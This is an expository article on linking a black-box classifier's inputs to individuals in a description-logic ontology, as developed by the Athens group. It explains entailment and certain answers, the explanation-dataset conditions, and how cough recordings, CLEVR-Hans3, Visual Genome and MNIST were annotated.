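# Linking a black-box classifier's inputs to ontology individuals so that explanations use domain vocabulary

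## Background: classifiers, ontologies and what it means for a fact to follow

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs into "dog" and "cat", or recorded coughs into "seek medical advice" and "no medical advice". An ontology is a formal description of the vocabulary of some field, from which a computer can work out that a dry cough is a cough and that a cough is a finding about the lungs. In ontology-based explanation, a researcher describes a set of inputs in the ontology's terms, runs the classifier on them, and looks for a description that fits the inputs the classifier puts in one class and, ideally, no others. The resulting explanation uses terms a doctor can understand, such as "sore throat" and "dry cough". Giorgos Stamou's group at the National Technical University of Athens has developed the idea furthest, in papers from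 2021 to 2023. Their method pairs each input with a named individual in a knowledge base, and much of it depends on what it means in logic for a fact to follow from other facts.

### Classifiers and explanations of them

*Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2022) defines a classifier as a function F: D → C, where D is the domain of feature data and C is a set of class names. Feature data is what the classifier takes as input, such as the pixel values of an image file, the samples of an audio recording or the characters of a text. The definition leaves out everything inside the classifier. Someone who treats F as a black box sees only which inputs go to which classes.

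Explaining F in terms of D is a problem because people rarely think in terms of D. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, a 2023 journal paper from the Athens group, gives a medical example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built classifiers that predicted from the sound of a patient's cough whether the patient should seek medical advice. Existing methods can explain such a prediction by reference to the audio signal. An engineer may find that useful, but most doctors would not, because they think in terms like "dry cough" and "sore throat", which do not appear in the signal. The problem is milder for images, since a person can at least look at a highlighted patch of pixels, but a patch over an animal's head doesn't show whether the ears, the fur or the mere presence of an animal mattered. Dervakos and colleagues also repeat a stronger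 concern from the literature, that explanations in terms of raw features can mislead as well as puzzle.

Some models, such as decision trees, need no separate explanation because a reader can follow their steps to see how they arrive at a class. Deep neural networks can't be read this way, but they typically perform better, so researchers often accept the opacity and explain the finished model from outside, by feeding it data and observing its behaviour. These post-hoc explanations can be local or global. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the classifier assigned one patient's recording to "seek medical advice". A global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour over many inputs, as in "images that depict a wild animal go to the class *zoo*". Global explanations are easier to contradict, since one photograph of a wild animal that the classifier puts elsewhere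 counts against the statement. The Athens group sets out to produce global explanations.

### Individuals, concepts and roles

These statements are written in a description logic, one of a family of languages that Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, trace back to modelling languages of the mid-1980s. The family now underpins OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard ontology language. Most description logics are fragments of first-order logic, small enough that an algorithm can always determine whether a statement follows. There are many of them because a more expressive language makes reasoning slower, and different applications need different balances of expressiveness and speed.

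A description logic starts from three kinds of names. Individual names refer to single things, such as a patient p4 or a symptom s6. Concept names refer to classes of things, such as DryCough. Role names refer to relations between two things, such as hasFinding, which links patients to their symptoms. These correspond respectively to constants, unary predicates and binary predicates in first-order logic.

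We can write two kinds of statement with these names. Assertions are facts about named things. For example, DryCough(s6) means that s6 is a dry cough, and hasFinding(p4, s6) means that patient p4 has the finding s6. General axioms are about whole classes or relations. For example, DryCough ⊑ Cough means that every dry cough is a cough. The set of assertions is called the ABox, the set of general axioms is called the TBox, and together they make up a knowledge base. Baader, Horrocks and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Description Logic*, compare the TBox to a database's schema and the ABox to its data. This comparison is roughly right, but it does not hold for missing information.

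Usage varies a little between authors. Krötzsch and his co-authors put axioms about roles in a third box, the RBox, while Bienvenu and Ortiz (2015), in *Ontology-Mediated Query Answering with Data-Tractable Description Logics*, count them as part of the TBox. Writers use the word "ontology" even more loosely. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) note in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* that some mean the TBox by it and others the whole knowledge base.

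Constructors build complex concepts out of simple ones. Published description logics have a dozen or more, but explanations like the Athens one need only a few. The table below lists those few, along with inclusion, which is a kind of axiom, not a constructor.

| Notation | Name | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ⊓ D | conjunction | things that are both C and D | Female ⊓ Parent: female parents |
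| ∃r.C | existential restriction ("has some") | things that stand in relation r to at least one C | ∃hasFinding.Cough: whoever has some finding that is a cough |
| {a} | nominal | the class whose only member is a | {p4}: patient p4 and nothing else |
| C ⊑ D | inclusion | every C is a D | DryCough ⊑ Cough: every dry cough is a cough |

The symbol ⊤ denotes the class of all things. A definition is written C ≡ D, which means that C is included in D and D is included in C.

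The placement of brackets changes the meaning of a "has some" concept. Sarker and colleagues reproduce an old machine-learning puzzle about toy trains, in which the concept ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short) describes exactly the trains on one side of the picture. It requires at least one car that is both closed and short. A train can satisfy (∃hasCar.Closed) ⊓ (∃hasCar.Short) without such a car, by having one long closed car and one short open car.

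A nominal is a class with exactly one member, such as {john}. Nominals can be combined with the union sign ⊔, read "or", to define a class by listing its members, as Krötzsch and colleagues do with Beatle ≡ {john} ⊔ {paul} ⊔ {george} ⊔ {ringo}. They also allow any assertion to be written as a general axiom. For example, {julia} ⊑ Mother means the same as Mother(julia). Separating general knowledge in the TBox from particular data in the ABox therefore organizes the ontology but has no deeper logical significance.

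The software attaches no meaning to these names. If K17 replaced DryCough throughout a knowledge base, every inference would still hold. The logic also does not link the name p4 to a particular audio file, so an explanation dataset needs a separate map from individuals to inputs.

### Models and entailment

If the names have no built-in meaning, what makes one statement follow from others? The answer is to consider every meaning that the names could have. An interpretation I consists of a non-empty set Δ, its domain, and an assignment of meanings. Each individual name a gets an element aᴵ of Δ, each concept name A gets a subset Aᴵ of Δ, and each role name r gets a set rᴵ of pairs of elements. The meanings of complex concepts then follow:

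- (C ⊓ D)ᴵ is the intersection Cᴵ ∩ Dᴵ.
- (∃r.C)ᴵ is the set of all x for which some y exists with (x, y) ∈ rᴵ and y ∈ Cᴵ.
- {a}ᴵ is the set that contains aᴵ alone.

An inclusion C ⊑ D holds in I if Cᴵ ⊆ Dᴵ. An assertion C(a) holds if aᴵ ∈ Cᴵ, and r(a, b) holds if (aᴵ, bᴵ) ∈ rᴵ. An interpretation is a model of a knowledge base K if every statement in K holds in it. One can think of a model as a possible state of the world in which everything in K is true. K entails a statement α, written K ⊨ α, if α holds in every model of K.

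A small example from Baader and colleagues illustrates the definition of when a fact follows. Their TBox defines a teacher as a person who teaches some course: Teacher ≡ Person ⊓ ∃teaches.Course. The ABox contains Person(Mary), Course(CS600) and teaches(Mary, CS600), but no assertion that Mary is a teacher. In any model, CS600 is in the set of courses and Mary is paired with it under *teaches*, so Mary is in (∃teaches.Course)ᴵ. She is also in the set of persons, and the TBox makes the intersection of these two sets equal to the set of teachers, so Teacher(Mary) holds in every model. Reasoning software works in roughly the same way, because a knowledge base can have infinitely many models and no program could test them one at a time. The designers of reasoners instead devise deduction procedures and prove that these agree with the definition of when a fact follows.

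Two properties of entailment matter to anyone who annotates data. The first is monotonicity, which means that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion, because it can only rule out models. The second is that an inconsistent knowledge base entails every statement, because it has no models in which a statement could be false. Baader and Nutt, in their chapter of *The Description Logic Handbook*, give the example of an ABox that contains both Mother(MARY) and Father(MARY). This ABox is consistent by itself, because the two concepts could overlap, but adding a TBox under which no mother is a father makes the knowledge base inconsistent. A single careless annotation can do this, so people usually check a knowledge base for consistency before drawing conclusions from it.

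### What the knowledge base leaves open

Baader and Nutt use a family example to explain how an ABox differs from a database. Suppose the only recorded fact about Peter is hasChild(PETER, HARRY). A database represents exactly one state of the world, in which Peter has one child. The ABox has many models. In some, Harry is an only child, and in others he has siblings. So even if the ABox also states that Harry is male, it does not follow that all of Peter's children are male. That conclusion requires an explicit statement that Peter has at most one child.

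Under the open-world assumption, anything the knowledge base neither states nor implies is unknown, whereas a database treats it as false. For example, if an annotator records a wolf and a tree in a photograph, it does not follow that the photograph contains no house.

Axioms also behave differently from the integrity rules of a database, and Krötzsch and colleagues say that confusing the two is a very common source of modelling errors. For example, an ontology might contain the axiom that anyone who is somebody's son is male, and the single fact that John is a son of Julia. A database with such a rule would report an error because John's sex is not recorded, whereas a description-logic reasoner would infer that John is male. They also warn that models may contain things without names. If Julia has at least three children and the ABox names only John, there is no contradiction, because the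 other two can exist in every model without being named.

Open-world reasoning can sometimes give a definite answer despite missing information. The classic demonstration is the Oedipus example, also in Baader and Nutt's chapter. In the ABox, Iokaste has two children, Oedipus and Polyneikes. Polyneikes is also a child of Oedipus, and Thersandros is a child of Polyneikes. Oedipus is a patricide and Thersandros is not, but there is no information about Polyneikes. The query is whether Iokaste has a child who is a patricide and who has a child who is not. The answer is yes, because in every model Polyneikes either is a patricide or is not. If he is, he is the child in question, because his child Thersandros is not a patricide. If he is not, the child in question is Oedipus, who is a patricide and has Polyneikes as a child. The ABox does not determine which of the two it is.

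### Queries and certain answers

An explanation has to pick out a group of inputs, so it needs a way to ask which individuals fit a description. A conjunctive query does this. It is a list of conditions, each of the form C(u) or r(u, v), where u and v are variables, and all the conditions must hold together. The Athens papers concentrate on queries with one answer variable, x, because a classifier of the kind they study takes one item at a time. The remaining variables stand for "something or other". For example,

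q = {Image(x), depicts(x, y), WildAnimal(y)}

asks for every x that is an image and depicts something that is a wild animal. This query amounts to the concept Image ⊓ ∃depicts.WildAnimal. Other queries go beyond what the constructors in the table can express, for instance a request for images that depict two things of which one stands next to the other. On the other hand, the format has no "not" and no "or".

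Within a single interpretation, a match assigns an element of the domain to each variable so that every condition holds, and an individual a is an answer if some match sends x to aᴵ. A knowledge base has many models, and an individual may be an answer in some but not in others. The certain answers are the individuals that are answers in every model, and their set is usually written cert(q, K). The match may differ from model to model, as it does with Iokaste's child, and it may involve elements that no individual name refers to. In Bienvenu and Ortiz's restaurant example, the ABox lists a dish p1 as penne arrabbiata, and the TBox contains an axiom that every such dish has some pasta as an ingredient. A query for things with pasta in them then has p1 as a certain answer, though the ABox does not name any pasta.

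Dervakos and colleagues have a still smaller example, about a picture of a wolf. It needs two lines:

- ABox: Image(a), depicts(a, b), Wolf(b)
- TBox: Wolf ⊑ WildAnimal

With an empty TBox, a is not a certain answer to the query q from above, because the ABox does not mention WildAnimal. One model without a match proves this. Let the domain be {1, 2}, let a denote 1 and b denote 2, and set Image = {1}, depicts = {(1, 2)}, Wolf = {2} and WildAnimal = ∅. All three assertions hold, and no wild animal exists for y to match. The wolf is a wild animal in some other models, but a certain answer must hold in every model, so cert(q, K) is empty.

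Once the axiom is added, the interpretation just described is no longer a model, because its set of wolves is not contained in its set of wild animals. In every remaining model, bᴵ is a wolf and therefore a wild animal, so assigning aᴵ to x and bᴵ to y gives a match. The set of certain answers changes from empty to {a}, although the picture and its annotation have not changed.

*Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, 2016) gives a medical example that combines two records, that Melanie has listeriosis and that Paul has Lyme disease, with the general knowledge that both diseases are bacterial infections. A search for patients with bacterial infections should return both people, though neither record contains the phrase. For Bienvenu and Ortiz, the main reasons to put an ontology over data include letting users ask questions in words close to their own way of thinking about the field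 and giving them more complete answers. However, the ontology makes answering harder, both conceptually and computationally.

Axioms also help with explanation because a query cannot list alternatives with "or". Suppose a classifier assigns pictures of giraffes and pictures of zebras to the class *zoo*. No condition on a single species covers both, but if an axiom places giraffes and zebras under WildAnimal, a query can use that class to cover them.

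## The map from ontology individuals to classifier inputs

The Athens group uses a function M to map each individual that represents a classifier input to that input's feature data. M is simple, and most of the conditions around it separate what the ontology implies from what the classifier does.

### How the map entered the framework

The first version, which Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues presented in the 2021 workshop paper *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, had no map from individuals to classifier inputs. It defined a classifier as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each name in a subset of the individual names. On this definition the classifier takes p4 itself as input, and an explanation is a query whose certain answers are exactly the individuals with the value 1. The authors knew that neural networks take images rather than names, and they noted that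 knowledge graphs usually store such data as values attached to the individual, but they left the data out of the theory "for simplicity". In the experiment they still computed the classifier's output from image files. The paper has a short section on the "explanation dataset", but describes it only in prose, as data that one can feed to the classifier, together with descriptions in a description logic.

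In February 2022 Dervakos and colleagues turned that prose into a definition that includes the map M. In this definition the classifier's domain is feature data, and the name and the file are separate objects. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues adopted the definition in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of queries*, which they submitted to the journal *Semantic Web* in 2022. The editors asked for a major revision, rejected the revised version, and in May 2023 accepted a further submission with "semantic" added to the title. *Structure Your Data* (2024) attributes the term "explanation dataset" to a 2022 paper by Filandrianos and colleagues, although the 2021 workshop paper already has a section under that heading.

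Separating names from recordings lets us state what the classifier does with a recording that nobody has named, which is impossible if its domain consists of names. The classifier accepts any recording, and M picks out the few that have descriptions. Either side can also be changed while keeping the other. For example, a hospital that had chest X-rays of the same patients could explain an X-ray classifier with the same knowledge base and a new M.

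### The definition

Let D be a domain of feature data, C a set of class names, and V = ⟨IN, CN, RN⟩ a vocabulary of individual names, concept names and role names. CN has to include all the class names in C and one special concept name, Exemplar. Let EN ⊆ IN be the set of exemplars. An explanation dataset is then a pair E = ⟨M, S⟩, where M: EN → D is a function from exemplars to feature data, and S = ⟨T, A⟩ is a knowledge base over V with TBox T and ABox A. S must satisfy four conditions:

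- The assertion Exemplar(a) is in A if and only if a is in EN.
- The concept name Exemplar does not occur in T.
- The names of the exemplars do not occur in T.
- The class names in C do not occur anywhere in S.

The vocabulary includes the class names as concepts, even though the knowledge base S may not use them, because an explanation rule ends in a class name, as in "… → MedicalAdvice(x)".

### Five patients

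*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* gives an invented example with cough recordings from five patients. The exemplars are the patients, so EN = {p1, p2, p3, p4, p5}, and M maps each patient to their recording. Eight more individuals, s1 to s8, are the patients' findings, which medical professionals have described in clinical terms. (Dyspnoea is shortness of breath.) The last column of the table gives classifier F's output for each recording.

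| Exemplar | Findings | Feature data | Output of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | s1, a sore throat | M(p1), audio | NoMedicalAdvice |
| p2 | s2, dyspnoea | M(p2), audio | NoMedicalAdvice |
| p3 | s3, a sore throat; s4, dyspnoea | M(p3), audio | MedicalAdvice |
| p4 | s5, a sore throat; s6, a dry cough | M(p4), audio | MedicalAdvice |
| p5 | s7, a sore throat; s8, a loose cough | M(p5), audio | MedicalAdvice |

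Only the first two columns belong to the ABox. For p4, they represent five assertions: Exemplar(p4), hasFinding(p4, s5), SoreThroat(s5), hasFinding(p4, s6) and DryCough(s6). The whole ABox has 21 assertions, of which five mark the exemplars, eight link patients to findings and eight give each finding's type. The only role in the vocabulary is hasFinding.

The TBox has six axioms, modelled on SNOMED CT, a standard terminology for clinical records:

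- LooseCough ⊑ Cough
- DryCough ⊑ Cough
- Cough ⊑ LungFinding
- Dyspnoea ⊑ LungFinding
- LungFinding ⊑ Finding
- SoreThroat ⊑ Finding

They class dyspnoea and both types of cough as lung findings, but not sore throat. The ABox records a cough only for p4 and p5, although all five recordings are of coughs. This is not a contradiction under the open-world assumption, since the experts may not have entered a cough for the other three.

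The classifier's side of the example is the positive set. For a set of exemplars I ⊆ EN and a class name C (here a single class, not the whole set), the definition is

pos(F, I, C) = {a ∈ I : F(M(a)) = C}.

To compute pos(F, EN, C), one looks up each exemplar's recording, runs the classifier on it, and keeps the exemplar if the output is C. Here F(M(p3)), F(M(p4)) and F(M(p5)) are MedicalAdvice, and F(M(p1)) and F(M(p2)) are NoMedicalAdvice. So pos(F, EN, MedicalAdvice) = {p3, p4, p5}, and pos(F, EN, NoMedicalAdvice) = {p1, p2}.

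This computation does not use the knowledge base. If an expert changed p3's dyspnoea to a dry cough, the positive set would stay the same, because the recording would not have changed. Retraining the classifier could change the positive set, but it would not change the certain answers to any query over S. The positive set and the certain answers both consist of names from EN, so one can compare them and search for explanations by looking for a query whose certain answers match the positive set.

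### What each condition prevents

Every explanation query contains the condition Exemplar(x), which restricts the answers to individuals that have feature data, provided the ABox marks the right individuals. Suppose an annotator forgets to assert Exemplar(p1). A query for exemplars with a sore throat should return p1, p3, p4 and p5, and p1 is the one counterexample to the claim that the classifier sends everyone with a sore throat to a doctor. Without the assertion, the query returns only p3, p4 and p5, which is exactly the positive set, so the claim wrongly appears to be true.

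The opposite mistake is to mark too many individuals as exemplars. If the ABox contained Exemplar(s1), a query for exemplars that are sore throats would return s1. But s1 is a finding and has no recording, so M(s1) does not exist and the classifier has no input to run on. As Dervakos and colleagues explain, this matters because the outputs on the exemplars are the only information anyone is sure to have about an unknown classifier.

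Exemplar may not occur in the TBox because an axiom could produce the same fault indirectly. Suppose the hospital's records also mention a patient p6, who has a sore throat but never made a recording, and someone adds ∃hasFinding.⊤ ⊑ Exemplar ("whoever has a finding is an exemplar"). Then p6 is an exemplar without anyone having asserted it, and appears among the answers with no output to compare. The group's central proof depends on ruling this out, because its first step is that a query containing Exemplar(x) returns exactly the members of EN that satisfy the rest of the query.

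Putting Exemplar on the left of an axiom causes a different problem. Since all the recordings are of coughs, a knowledge engineer might reasonably write Exemplar ⊑ ∃hasFinding.Cough. A query for exemplars with a cough, which used to return p4 and p5, would then return all five. It may well be useful to record that information, but it should be asserted in the ABox for each patient, because Exemplar only labels the items in a test set and shouldn't imply medical findings. The axiom would assign a cough to every patient added to the dataset later, including one who only cleared his throat.

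Banning exemplars' names from the TBox prevents an ontology from using nominals to define a concept as a list of exemplars. For example, the axiom AtRisk ≡ {p3} ⊔ {p4} ⊔ {p5} defines AtRisk by listing the three patients whom the classifier sends to a doctor. A query for exemplars that are AtRisk then matches the positive set perfectly, but the explanation is worthless because it repeats the classifier's output under a medical-sounding name. This safeguard is weaker than the others, since the definition still allows an annotator to get the same result by asserting AtRisk(p3), AtRisk(p4) and AtRisk(p5) in the ABox. The published proof does not use this condition either. The condition does keep everything specific to an exemplar in the ABox, where a reader can inspect it, and it allows the TBox to be exchanged for another ontology without changing the description of any patient.

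Dervakos and colleagues exclude the class names from S so that they take no part in the reasoning. Without this exclusion, someone might enter a medical guideline that anyone short of breath should see a doctor as ∃hasFinding.Dyspnoea ⊑ MedicalAdvice. The knowledge base would then imply MedicalAdvice(p2), although the classifier outputs NoMedicalAdvice for p2. Worse, the rule "if a patient has dyspnoea, the class is MedicalAdvice" would follow from the ontology alone, so it would pass as a correct explanation of this classifier and also of one that outputs NoMedicalAdvice for every patient. When someone later tests a rule, they add the classifier's outputs as temporary assertions such as MedicalAdvice(p3). Because of the exclusion, these are the only statements about MedicalAdvice that the test can use.

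This condition is easy to break because most datasets come with the true class of each item. Liartis and colleagues used the test images of CLEVR-Hans3, a set of pictures of coloured solids in three classes with 750 test images each. Their neural network assigned only 118 of the 750 images in class 1 to that class. It also put seven images from the other classes there, so the positive set has 125 members. If the true labels had gone into the knowledge base under the classifier's class names, 632 images that the network assigned to other classes would have counted as class 1, and the resulting rules would have described the dataset's labels instead of the network. Someone who wants the true labels in the descriptions can still include them under a different concept name.

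Other designs put the classes in the graph. In *OCCAM* (2026), a system that builds an ontology for a black-box vision model, classes are nodes alongside images and concepts, and an edge records which class the model predicted for an image. The graph is meant to record the model's behaviour, so the predictions belong in it. The Athens construction instead needs a description of the inputs that does not depend on the classifier, because otherwise the comparison with the positive set would be circular.

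### What the map does and does not connect

M maps each exemplar, an individual in the ontology, to exactly one item of feature data. An item need not have an exemplar, and nearly all the cough recordings in the world have none. The classifier still gives an output for such a recording, but the recording has no description, and no query can return it because queries return names, which it lacks.

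The definition also allows two exemplars to share an item. Suppose two experts disagree about p4's cough, and the dataset's builder enters the patient under two names, one with a dry cough and one with a loose cough. M maps both names to the same recording. The classifier gives each recording one output, so the positive set contains either both names or neither, no matter how much their descriptions differ.

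M links a whole patient to a whole recording and does not equate any feature with any concept. The dry cough s6 has no value under M, so nothing in the explanation dataset indicates which seconds of the audio contain it, or whether it is audible. Similarly, M maps the individual for a photograph to an image file but does not map the individual for the wolf in it to a patch of pixels. Conversely, the length of a recording is easy to read off the file, but a query can mention it only if an annotator has entered it as an assertion.

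Some other methods do map a classifier's input features to concepts in an ontology. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) describes one that then uses the ontology to guide the extraction of a decision tree. It also lists aligning a model's data with semantic knowledge as one of the main challenges for this kind of work. Mapping features to concepts is practical when the features already have names, such as age or income. An audio sample or a pixel has no obvious counterpart in SNOMED CT, and the Athens group avoids having to find one by pairing whole items with whole individuals.

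Researchers disagree about whether this is a strength. Menis Mastromichalakis, Dervakos and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers Using Knowledge Graphs*, present it as one because terminology that is independent of the classifier's features allows the same classifier to have different explanations for different users. A reviewer of *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* concluded from the same independence that experts use the framework to "rationalize" the classifier's output, and that in a sense the results are not explanations of the classifier. M can't settle this, since it would be the same function whether the network responded to dry coughs or to background noise.

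### New inputs without annotations

Rafael Penaloza, who reviewed the journal submission in March 2022, objected that the method explains training and test instances, whereas the purpose of explaining a black-box classifier is to understand new ones. He added that new instances have no semantic annotations, and that the classifier would be unnecessary if they did.

Liartis and colleagues replied that Penaloza was describing the aim of local explanations. Their own explanations are global and describe the model's general behaviour, which they study using the explanation dataset. They expanded the introduction to clarify this distinction. In his second review, in September 2022, Penaloza did not raise the issue of new inputs again. He was still unconvinced, but he now focused on his other objection, that nothing guarantees a link between the annotations and the classifier.

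The reply succeeds as a defence of the method's purpose. Finding out how a classifier treats recordings from patients with sore throats requires some annotated recordings, but these need not include future patients. Penaloza's last step also seems too quick, because annotations make a classifier redundant only if they already contain its answer. A nurse who can recognise a dry cough may still want help deciding whether the patient should seek medical advice.

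The definition does not support a claim as broad as "behaviour in general", though, because the positive set contains only exemplars. If a sixth patient with a sore throat and a dry cough sends in a recording and the classifier outputs NoMedicalAdvice, this does not refute any rule about p1 to p5, because there is no individual p6 that could meet the rule's conditions. The case counts only if someone creates p6, marks it as an exemplar, describes its findings and extends M to the new recording. The journal paper includes this limit when it introduces its example, prefacing the rule with "on this dataset".

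Generalising from the exemplars to other recordings requires assuming that the exemplars resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. The definition does not require this resemblance, and the group's advice on choosing exemplars makes it less likely. Dervakos and colleagues tested how many CLEVR-Hans3 images they needed to recover the known descriptions of all three classes from the true labels. They succeeded with 600 or more, but also with as few as 43 when they chose the images strategically, favouring pairs from different classes with similar descriptions. Such a set is good for exposing wrong rules, but it is not a random sample, so one can't use it to estimate how often a rule will hold for new inputs.

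The usual remedy is to hold back some annotated items and check the rules on them. The journal paper reports doing this in its experiment on the Mushroom dataset. That dataset is a table, and the entries in each row serve as both the classifier's input and the semantic description, so a new row is already annotated. With cough recordings, an expert would have to annotate each item used in the check, so Penaloza's objection applies again, this time as a question of how much expert time the check would take.

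Local explanations also require annotation. In 2023 the group turned to counterfactual explanations with *Choose your Data Wisely*, which looks for a minimal set of edits to a single sample that would change the classifier's output. It measures the edits by the sample's meaning rather than its raw features. According to *Structure Your Data*, the first step of this procedure is again to curate an explanation dataset.

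## Describing the exemplars in the ABox

The map M determines which picture or recording belongs to an exemplar, but not what the knowledge base contains about it. Someone has to decide which things in a picture get their own names, which concepts apply to them and which roles connect them. In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, the Athens group makes these decisions for four datasets: a table about mushrooms, computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, photographs, and handwritten digits.

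### A table of mushrooms

The Mushroom dataset has 8,124 rows and 22 columns, such as cap shape, cap surface and habitat. Every column is categorical, taking one of a few named values. The group created a concept for each combination of column and value, which gave 123 concepts. Each row became an individual, and each cell became an assertion, such as CapShapeFlat(row1) or CapSurfaceFibrous(row1). Each row therefore has 22 of these assertions, plus one marking it as an exemplar, such as Exemplar(row1). There are no roles, and the only individuals are the rows. The group used between 100 and 4,000 rows at a time. A column of continuous numbers, such as weight, would not fit this scheme unless it were first divided into ranges or the ontology used a more expressive logic.

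The scheme works because a mushroom has one cap. The concept name CapShapeFlat already attaches the flatness to the cap, so the cap doesn't need its own individual name. The group included this dataset only to compare its method with others that extract rules from tables, and did not regard such data as the method's intended use.

### Pictures of solids

An image in CLEVR-Hans3 shows several objects, each with a size, colour, material and shape. Liartis and colleagues took these properties from the dataset's metadata files. They created an individual for each of the 2,250 test images, which are the exemplars, and for each object in them. The vocabulary consists of the concepts Image and Object, 15 concepts for the properties (two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes), and a single role, *contains*.

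Suppose that picture i1 shows a large grey metal cube, a large red rubber cylinder and a small yellow metal sphere. Its description is:

- Exemplar(i1), Image(i1)
- contains(i1, o1), Large(o1), Gray(o1), Metal(o1), Cube(o1)
- contains(i1, o2), Large(o2), Red(o2), Rubber(o2), Cylinder(o2)
- contains(i1, o3), Small(o3), Yellow(o3), Metal(o3), Sphere(o3)

That makes 17 assertions, and a picture with n solids needs 2 + 5n. The list can omit Object(o1) because the TBox has an axiom for each property, such as Cube ⊑ Object. The description also omits the solids' positions, so queries cannot determine whether the cube is to the left of the sphere.

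To see why the solids need names, suppose picture A shows a large cube and a grey sphere, and picture B shows a large sphere and a grey cube. If the ABox attached these properties to the pictures themselves, it would contain Large(A), Cube(A), Gray(A) and Sphere(A), and the same four assertions about B. Every query would then return both pictures or neither. With a name for each solid, the two descriptions differ:

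- A: contains(A, a1), Large(a1), Cube(a1), contains(A, a2), Gray(a2), Sphere(a2)
- B: contains(B, b1), Large(b1), Sphere(b1), contains(B, b2), Gray(b2), Cube(b2)

The query {contains(x, y), Large(y), Cube(y)} needs a single y that is both large and a cube. It returns A but not B, because the ABox doesn't give both properties to any one solid in B.

In CLEVR-Hans3, a picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but in every training picture of that class the large cube is grey. Testing whether the colour affects the network's output requires distinguishing a large grey cube from a large red cube near a grey sphere.

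Longer concept names, like those in the mushroom table, would avoid the need to name the solids. Size, colour, material and shape have 2 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 96 full combinations. Queries also need partial combinations, such as "contains a large cube" with no colour or material given, which bring the total to 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 concepts instead of 15. For CLEVR-Hans3 the longer names would lose nothing, because *contains* is the only role and a query can only list the required solids one by one. This stops working once objects have relations to each other, because a single concept name would have to describe a whole arrangement.

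*Structure Your Data* gives two examples, both from traffic photographs, of what is lost when a description is only a set of concepts. A photograph of one cyclist gets the same description as a photograph of dozens. A set that contains a man on a bike and a helmet also doesn't show whether he is wearing the helmet, which matters when the classifier sorts safe drivers from unsafe ones. A role between the man and the helmet solves the second problem. Naming each cyclist only partly solves the first, because it records their number in the ABox but a conjunctive query still can't require two different cyclists, since its two variables may both match the same one.

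### Photographs and handwritten digits

Visual Genome contains more than 108,000 photographs that people have annotated with scene graphs, in which each node is an object and each edge is a relation between two objects. The labels come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by sense and arranges the senses from specific to general. The group ran a scene classifier on the whole collection and kept the 273 photographs that the classifier assigned to "Desert Sand" or "Desert Road", the two classes it confused most often.

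If one of these photographs, v1, shows a motorcycle on a road, the ABox might contain:

- Exemplar(v1), Image(v1), depicts(v1, m), depicts(v1, r)
- motorcycle.n.01(m), road.n.01(r), along.r.01(m, r)

The ending "n.01" marks the first sense of a noun. The 6,462 individuals consist of 273 photographs and 6,189 objects, or about 23 objects per photograph. The 1,155 concepts and 226 roles include every label in these graphs and all the more general senses above it in WordNet, so a general term can be in the vocabulary even if no annotator used it.

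Selecting exemplars by the classifier's output doesn't violate the definition, because the annotations already existed and don't depend on the classifier. But it limits what the explanations can cover. Every photograph is in one of the two desert classes, so a query can show what separates the two kinds of desert but not what separates either from a beach.

MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, has no descriptions of its images. The group chose 250 test images by hand and included unusual drawings of each digit, because small random selections had worked poorly for the mushrooms. This made the set hard for the classifier, which classified 99.2% of MNIST's test images correctly but only 73% of these. To describe the images, the group used ridge detection, an image-processing technique that traces narrow bright strokes as lines. The group rounded each line's angle to 0,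 45, 90 or 135 degrees, labelled its length short, medium or long, and recorded which cells of a three-by-three grid it passes through. Each line is an individual. The role *contains* links an image to its lines, and *intersects* links lines that cross.

| Dataset | Exemplars | Other individuals | Concepts | Roles | Source of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | up to 4,000 rows | none | 123 | none | the table itself |
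| CLEVR-Hans3 | 2,250 pictures | one per solid | 17, plus 3 class names | *contains* | metadata |
| Visual Genome | 273 photographs | 6,189 objects | 1,155 | 226 | human annotators |
| MNIST | 250 images | one per line | 18, plus 10 class names | *contains*, *intersects* | ridge detection |

### Who or what writes the assertions

Ideally, experts examine each exemplar and describe it in the terms of their field, as the doctors do in the cough example. The journal paper compares such a dataset to an exam that experts set for the classifier. Expert work is expensive, though, and the group did not commission any for these four datasets. The experiments use Visual Genome instead, but crowd workers labelled its everyday scenes, so its vocabulary is general English rather than professional terminology.

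Using existing metadata takes much less work, because one program can convert a whole dataset, but whoever built the dataset has already chosen the vocabulary. This does little harm for CLEVR-Hans3, since its metadata lists the properties that define the classes. The metadata is also reliable, because software drew the pictures from it. *Structure Your Data* converts a collection of bird photographs in a similar way. The photographs have no scene graphs, but their annotations list each bird's parts and each part's attributes, such as colour and shape. The conversion makes a node for the bird, links it to its parts with "has" edges, and links each part to its attributes.

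Automatic extraction takes almost no work per image and needs no existing annotations, but its vocabulary is limited to what the program can detect. Ridge detection finds lines, so the MNIST descriptions are about lines, which most people find hard to read as descriptions of digits. The group also considers automatic descriptions less trustworthy because most extraction procedures make mistakes, though it did not measure the errors of its ridge detector.

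Neural networks can now produce descriptions in ordinary words. *Structure Your Data* reports an early trial on unannotated photographs of drivers and pedestrians. One version used a scene-graph generator, and the other used a captioning model and a program that turned the captions into graphs. The two versions gave similar explanations, but some were too generic to be useful. The researchers attributed these to annotation errors, which they did not count.

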